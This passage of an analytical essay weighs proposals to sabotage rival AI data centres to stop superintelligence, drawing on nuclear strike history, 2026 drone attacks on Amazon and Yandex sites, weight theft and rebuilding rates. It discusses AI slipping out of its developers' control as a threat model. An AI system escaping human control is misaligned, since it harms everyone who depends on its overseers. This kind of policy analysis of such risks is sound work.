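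The news site Guancha called the idea extremely reckless and objected that Stokes was using a technology that does not yet exist to justify attacking civilian infrastructure. It acknowledged that a think tank's report is not government policy, but said that discussing such strikes openly poisons the atmosphere. Although this commentary is not an official reply, if Chinese planners read Stokes the same way, they have a new reason to protect or conceal their data centres. Johnson similarly warned in 1964 that a public threat would lead China to put air defences around its plants.

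### Unclear thresholds

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney find MAIM weaker than nuclear deterrence in seven ways. The most basic is that a nuclear launch is unmistakable, while a country can approach superintelligence in small steps, none of which seems worth a war. Its rivals may also misjudge how capable its systems are, even if it develops them in the open.

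Hendrycks and Khoja reply that one step would stand out, the point at which a large fleet of AI systems develops the next generation with no human researchers involved. They call this an intelligence recursion and expect it to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would give other countries time to react. David Abecassis, another critic, thinks it might take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that a vague threat can still work. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack might bring a nuclear response, without defining "sufficiently", and no rival has seemed willing to test the threshold.

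A vague threshold may be enough to make a rival cautious, but it is much less useful to a leader who has to decide whether the rival has crossed it. Companies already use AI to help with AI research, so the leader would have to know whether humans in a foreign laboratory were still doing any of the important work. Before the invasion of Iraq, American agencies could not agree on what some aluminium tubes were for, even though they could measure them and compare them with a known rocket. It is harder to tell what chips are being used for, since the same ones can train a new model or answer customers' questions.

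Hendrycks and Khoja also say that a rival that fortifies its data centres and refuses to negotiate would give "ample confirmation" of its belligerent intentions. This reasoning is dangerous, because a country that has heard threats to sabotage its data centres will want to protect them whatever it is doing inside. In 2003 American officials treated a lack of weapons in Iraq as evidence of concealment, and a government that reasoned this way about data centres could make a similar mistake.

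### Hidden computing and copied models

A state that wanted to attack today's largest AI projects would at least know where many of them are, because the data centres are enormous and give off a lot of heat. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that putting one deep underground could take three to five times as long as building it normally and raise the project's cost to hundreds of billions of dollars. A rival could also sabotage it during construction.

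Wildeford and Delaney answer that developers may learn to spread training across many smaller sites, and that a determined government might hide a large one despite the drawbacks. Barnett and Scher likewise think that rivals can see AI projects fairly well now but may not be able to in future. If they are right, a plan that depends on destroying a few big buildings could stop working before anyone knows whether the danger is real. In 2012, Ehud Barak had a similar worry about Iran's buried sites.

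AI models can be copied, which creates a problem that nuclear planners never had in this form. Training a model produces a set of numbers called weights, and anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model. Wildeford and Delaney think China could very likely steal an American model under current security. A country that can steal the leader's model will not fall far behind, so it has less reason to attack. In a reply below their essay, a defender of MAIM calls such theft arguably a kind of sabotage, since it narrows the gap. But a country can also copy its own weights to several places, so that destroying one data centre would not destroy the model.

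Barnett and Scher point out that security at AI companies would have to be strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing a model, but weak enough for rival governments to see what the companies were doing and interfere. A company can hardly aim for that balance, particularly when governments have far better hackers than terrorists do and can pass on what they take.

### What attacks on data centres did in 2026

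Attacks on data centres in two wars provide some evidence of the physical effects of such strikes, although none of the attackers was trying to stop a rival from building AGI. In March 2026 Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged another in Bahrain. Water from the fire suppression systems added to the damage, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. Six months later Amazon said it could not recover data held only at the worst-hit sites. Most customers had already resumed work elsewhere from backups or other copies.

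Ukraine then attacked Yandex, which runs Russia's main search engine and much of its cloud computing. On 8, 9 and 11 October drones hit three of the company's six large data centres. Two stopped working and the third lost several modules, according to Meduza's *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (2026). Kyiv called the attacks a response to Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centres. Meduza's *Ukrainian drone strikes have plunged Russia’s internet into crisis* reports that Yandex had regularly practised moving work to other sites when one closed, but the damage to three used up its spare capacity. Russians had trouble with taxis, maps, email, food deliveries and banking, according to The Moscow Times' *Nearly 3% of Cloud Customer Data Permanently Lost After Drone Strikes* (2026).

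Yandex's services recovered faster than its damaged data centres. Xinhua's *Russian IT giant Yandex resuming services following Ukrainian drone attacks* (2026) reported that some services were returning on the day of the third attack. By 29 October Yandex had restored the key functions of all its services, according to Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» после атак на дата-центры восстановил ключевые функции всех сервисов* (2026). Replacement equipment could take as long as six months to arrive, according to an industry source cited in The Insider's *Replacing equipment at Yandex data centers damaged by Ukrainian drones* (2026).

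On 10 November Yandex said it had recovered 97.16 per cent of customers' cloud data and could not recover the rest. Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026) estimated that the lost data might come to 100,000 terabytes. Customers who had used the company's backup tools lost nothing. Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» рассказал, как проходило восстановление после атак ВСУ на ЦОДы* (2026) reported that by early December Yandex had restored access to 99.99 per cent of the files on its storage service.

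The fate of the three supercomputers that Yandex uses to train AI models bears most directly on the proposals. On 16 October the Council on Foreign Relations expected the strikes to set back Russian AI, because these machines run on American chips that Russia cannot easily replace. Ten days later Yandex said that all three were undamaged and that it had moved them to new sites, according to Meduza's *Yandex moves all three of its supercomputers to new site* (2026). Two of them had been at Sasovo, one of the two sites that shut down. Yandex has reasons to reassure its customers and investors, but if its statement is true, an attack can close a data centre and leave the AI machines inside it intact. Once the owner moves them, the attacker's list of targets is out of date.

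These were drone attacks on ordinary commercial sites, and a great power could do much more damage. Even then, copies stored elsewhere would probably survive. Yandex and Amazon permanently lost data only when customers had kept it in one place, and an AI company that expects an attack will not keep its best model in one place.

### Fast rebuilding

Wildeford and Delaney argue that the target can rebuild its data centres or move its training elsewhere. This objection is stronger because countries are adding computing power so quickly. Suppose a country has 100 units of AI computing and doubles the total every year, installing 100 more units in the next year and 200 in the year after that. An attacker destroys 90 of the first 100. If the new machines arrive on schedule, the country has 110 units after one year instead of 200, and 310 after two years instead of 400. It is about ten months behind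 its original schedule after one year, and less than five months behind after two. It could make up some of the difference by moving chips from customers to researchers.

Replacement machines might arrive late. Insurers and investors would hesitate to back another building that might be bombed, and Hendrycks and Khoja think powerful states could block the supply of the best AI chips for months or years. An attacker could also keep striking, but that would mean fighting a long war.

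The value of a delay depends on what people do with it. Barnett and Scher want time for researchers to learn how to control advanced AI, which could take decades, while a government worried about a rival's power needs time to catch up or reach a deal. A strike may undermine both aims by making the rival more secretive and less careful. The advocate in the earlier single-strike calculation allowed a 10 per cent chance that the attack would harden the rival's resolve. Even on those figures, a strike that delayed the rival by less than about seven months would lose time on balance.

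### Nuclear retaliation

Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the American government said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike. They think a Chinese missile attack on an American data centre would be riskier still, and that China's leaders might rather risk American domination than nuclear war. William Hartung, an American arms analyst quoted by Guancha, said an American strike on Chinese data centres would risk a hot war between two nuclear powers.

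Delaney replies that a state would be unlikely to start with missiles. It could begin with cyberattacks and small acts of sabotage, which would show that it was serious and leave time to negotiate. Hendrycks and Khoja add that the race itself creates the danger. They argue that a country has a reason to fight if it believes a rival's superintelligence will soon disable its nuclear deterrent, whether or not anyone has written a theory of sabotage.

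This reply is convincing only if a country expects to lose its deterrent. Delaney doubts that even a superintelligence could find and disable every warhead, and dozens might survive an attempt. A government that shares his doubt does not need to strike right away.

Ukraine has hit data centres in nuclear-armed Russia without a nuclear reply, so such attacks do not automatically lead to nuclear war. But the two countries had been fighting for years, Russia had been attacking Ukrainian data centres, and Russia had not staked its survival on the target, Yandex. A surprise peacetime attack on a great power's most valuable programme would differ in all three respects. In the closest precedents, the Soviet Union after 1949 and China in 1969, the leaders who considered a strike held back.

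### The nuclear comparison, term by term

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the analogy say that AI has countless civilian uses, that it is digital and hard to detect, that private companies build it, and that experts disagree about its dangers. Hatz accepts these differences but thinks the comparison is still useful, because it can also show why a nuclear policy would fail for AI. The considerations that decided earlier debates about strikes can be compared with the case of AI one at a time.

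| Term | Nuclear programmes | AI programmes |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty about the threat | Advisers knew what a bomb could do and argued about dates and intentions | Experts also disagree about whether the technology would bring dominance or escape control |
| Target coverage | Attackers knew some plants and missed others | Large data centres are easy to find, but weights, research and smaller sites may survive |
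| Delay | American officials guessed four to five years for China in 1964 and later estimated about six months for Iran | No state has tried; fast growth in computing shortens any delay |
| Retaliation | Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons when attackers struck | The United States and China both have them |
| Justification | Iraq, Syria and Iran had promised not to build a bomb and to accept inspections | No treaty forbids training advanced AI |

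The case for attacking an AI programme is less certain than the case for attacking a nuclear programme was. In 1963, advisers already knew what a Chinese bomb could do. An adviser who wants to stop superintelligence has to defend a forecast of what the technology will do, as well as answer the old questions about how the rival would behave.

An attacker might find the targets in an AI programme more easily than those in a nuclear one, since a giant data centre is hard to miss, whereas American planners in 1964 feared that they had missed a reactor. But Johnson also thought that lasting damage would require destroying laboratories and probably killing scientists, because knowledge would survive the loss of the plants. That is at least as true of AI, so a government that planned to attack only machines would soon have reason to target people too. Delaney's list of what China might do to American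 AI includes assassinating leading researchers.

All the proposals are hard to justify, though in different ways. Hendrycks and Khoja say that the pursuit of dominance through superintelligence can count as an act of war, so sabotage is self-defence. General Orvil Anderson had made much the same argument about hostile arms programmes. Hendrycks and Khoja also describe MAIM as "AI preemption" and compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme, though both are prevention rather than preemption.

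Yudkowsky's proposed treaty would give an attack more legitimacy, but it would bind only the countries that signed it, and he would strike a country that had not signed. Johnson found in 1964 that even treaties with economic sanctions would not authorise bombing China. The Security Council could authorise force, but the United States, China and Russia can each veto a resolution against itself. The attacker would also have to account for harm to civilians. Two of the Yandex sites served both AI and ordinary customers, and people who had nothing to do with AI could not pay for things or call a taxi.

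### When the attacker runs the same programme

The AI proposals combine two fears, that a rival will control superintelligence and use it, and that nobody will control it. The second fear did not apply to nuclear bombs, which do not escape from their owners. A strike on the rival has some logic if the rival would control superintelligence, but if nobody would, the attacker's own programme is as dangerous as the rival's.

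Suppose two countries each have an independent 10 per cent chance of losing control of their AI, which would be a disaster for everyone. The chance that at least one of them loses control is 19 per cent, and permanently destroying one programme lowers it to 10 per cent. Stopping both would lower it to zero, and each government can stop its own without attacking anyone. A strike might also change the odds, because the attacker could take more care once it had no close rival, or the victim could cut corners on safety while rebuilding.

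Yudkowsky and Soares are consistent, because they would close every large AI programme, including America's. A government would be much harder to believe if it bombed a rival's data centres to prevent a loss of control while racing towards AGI itself. The United States had a weaker version of this problem in 1964, when it considered destroying China's few nuclear plants while keeping thousands of bombs of its own.

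The shared danger also gives rivals something to trade that they lacked in the nuclear cases. Delaney suggests that if China were worried enough to sabotage American AI, it would probably also accept limits on its own. The United States might then agree to a joint slowdown without seeming to surrender. The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that racing raises the risk of preventive war, especially when a country cannot credibly promise not to use AGI to dominate others. They prefer cooperation, perhaps with carefully designed deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja think states will not accept inspectors unless threatened with sabotage. History gives some support to both views. Iraq readmitted inspectors in 2002 under threat of invasion, but the bombing of Iran in 2025 drove inspectors out.

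In May 2026 President Donald Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, discussed AI in Beijing and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks, according to CNAS. Stokes wants the possible arrival of AGI on the agenda. Such talks would still fall far short of a limit on AI, which would need an agreed threshold and a way to check what happens inside data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems could one day do the checking and report only whether a site complies, without revealing its secrets to human inspectors.

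The two sides would also have to agree on who gives up more. Hatz's review cites research suggesting that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it seemed designed to preserve America's nuclear lead. In 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs. By the estimate that Stokes uses, its lead over China in advanced AI is only months, so under a freeze now, the country that is behind would have to give up less than the Soviet Union would have.
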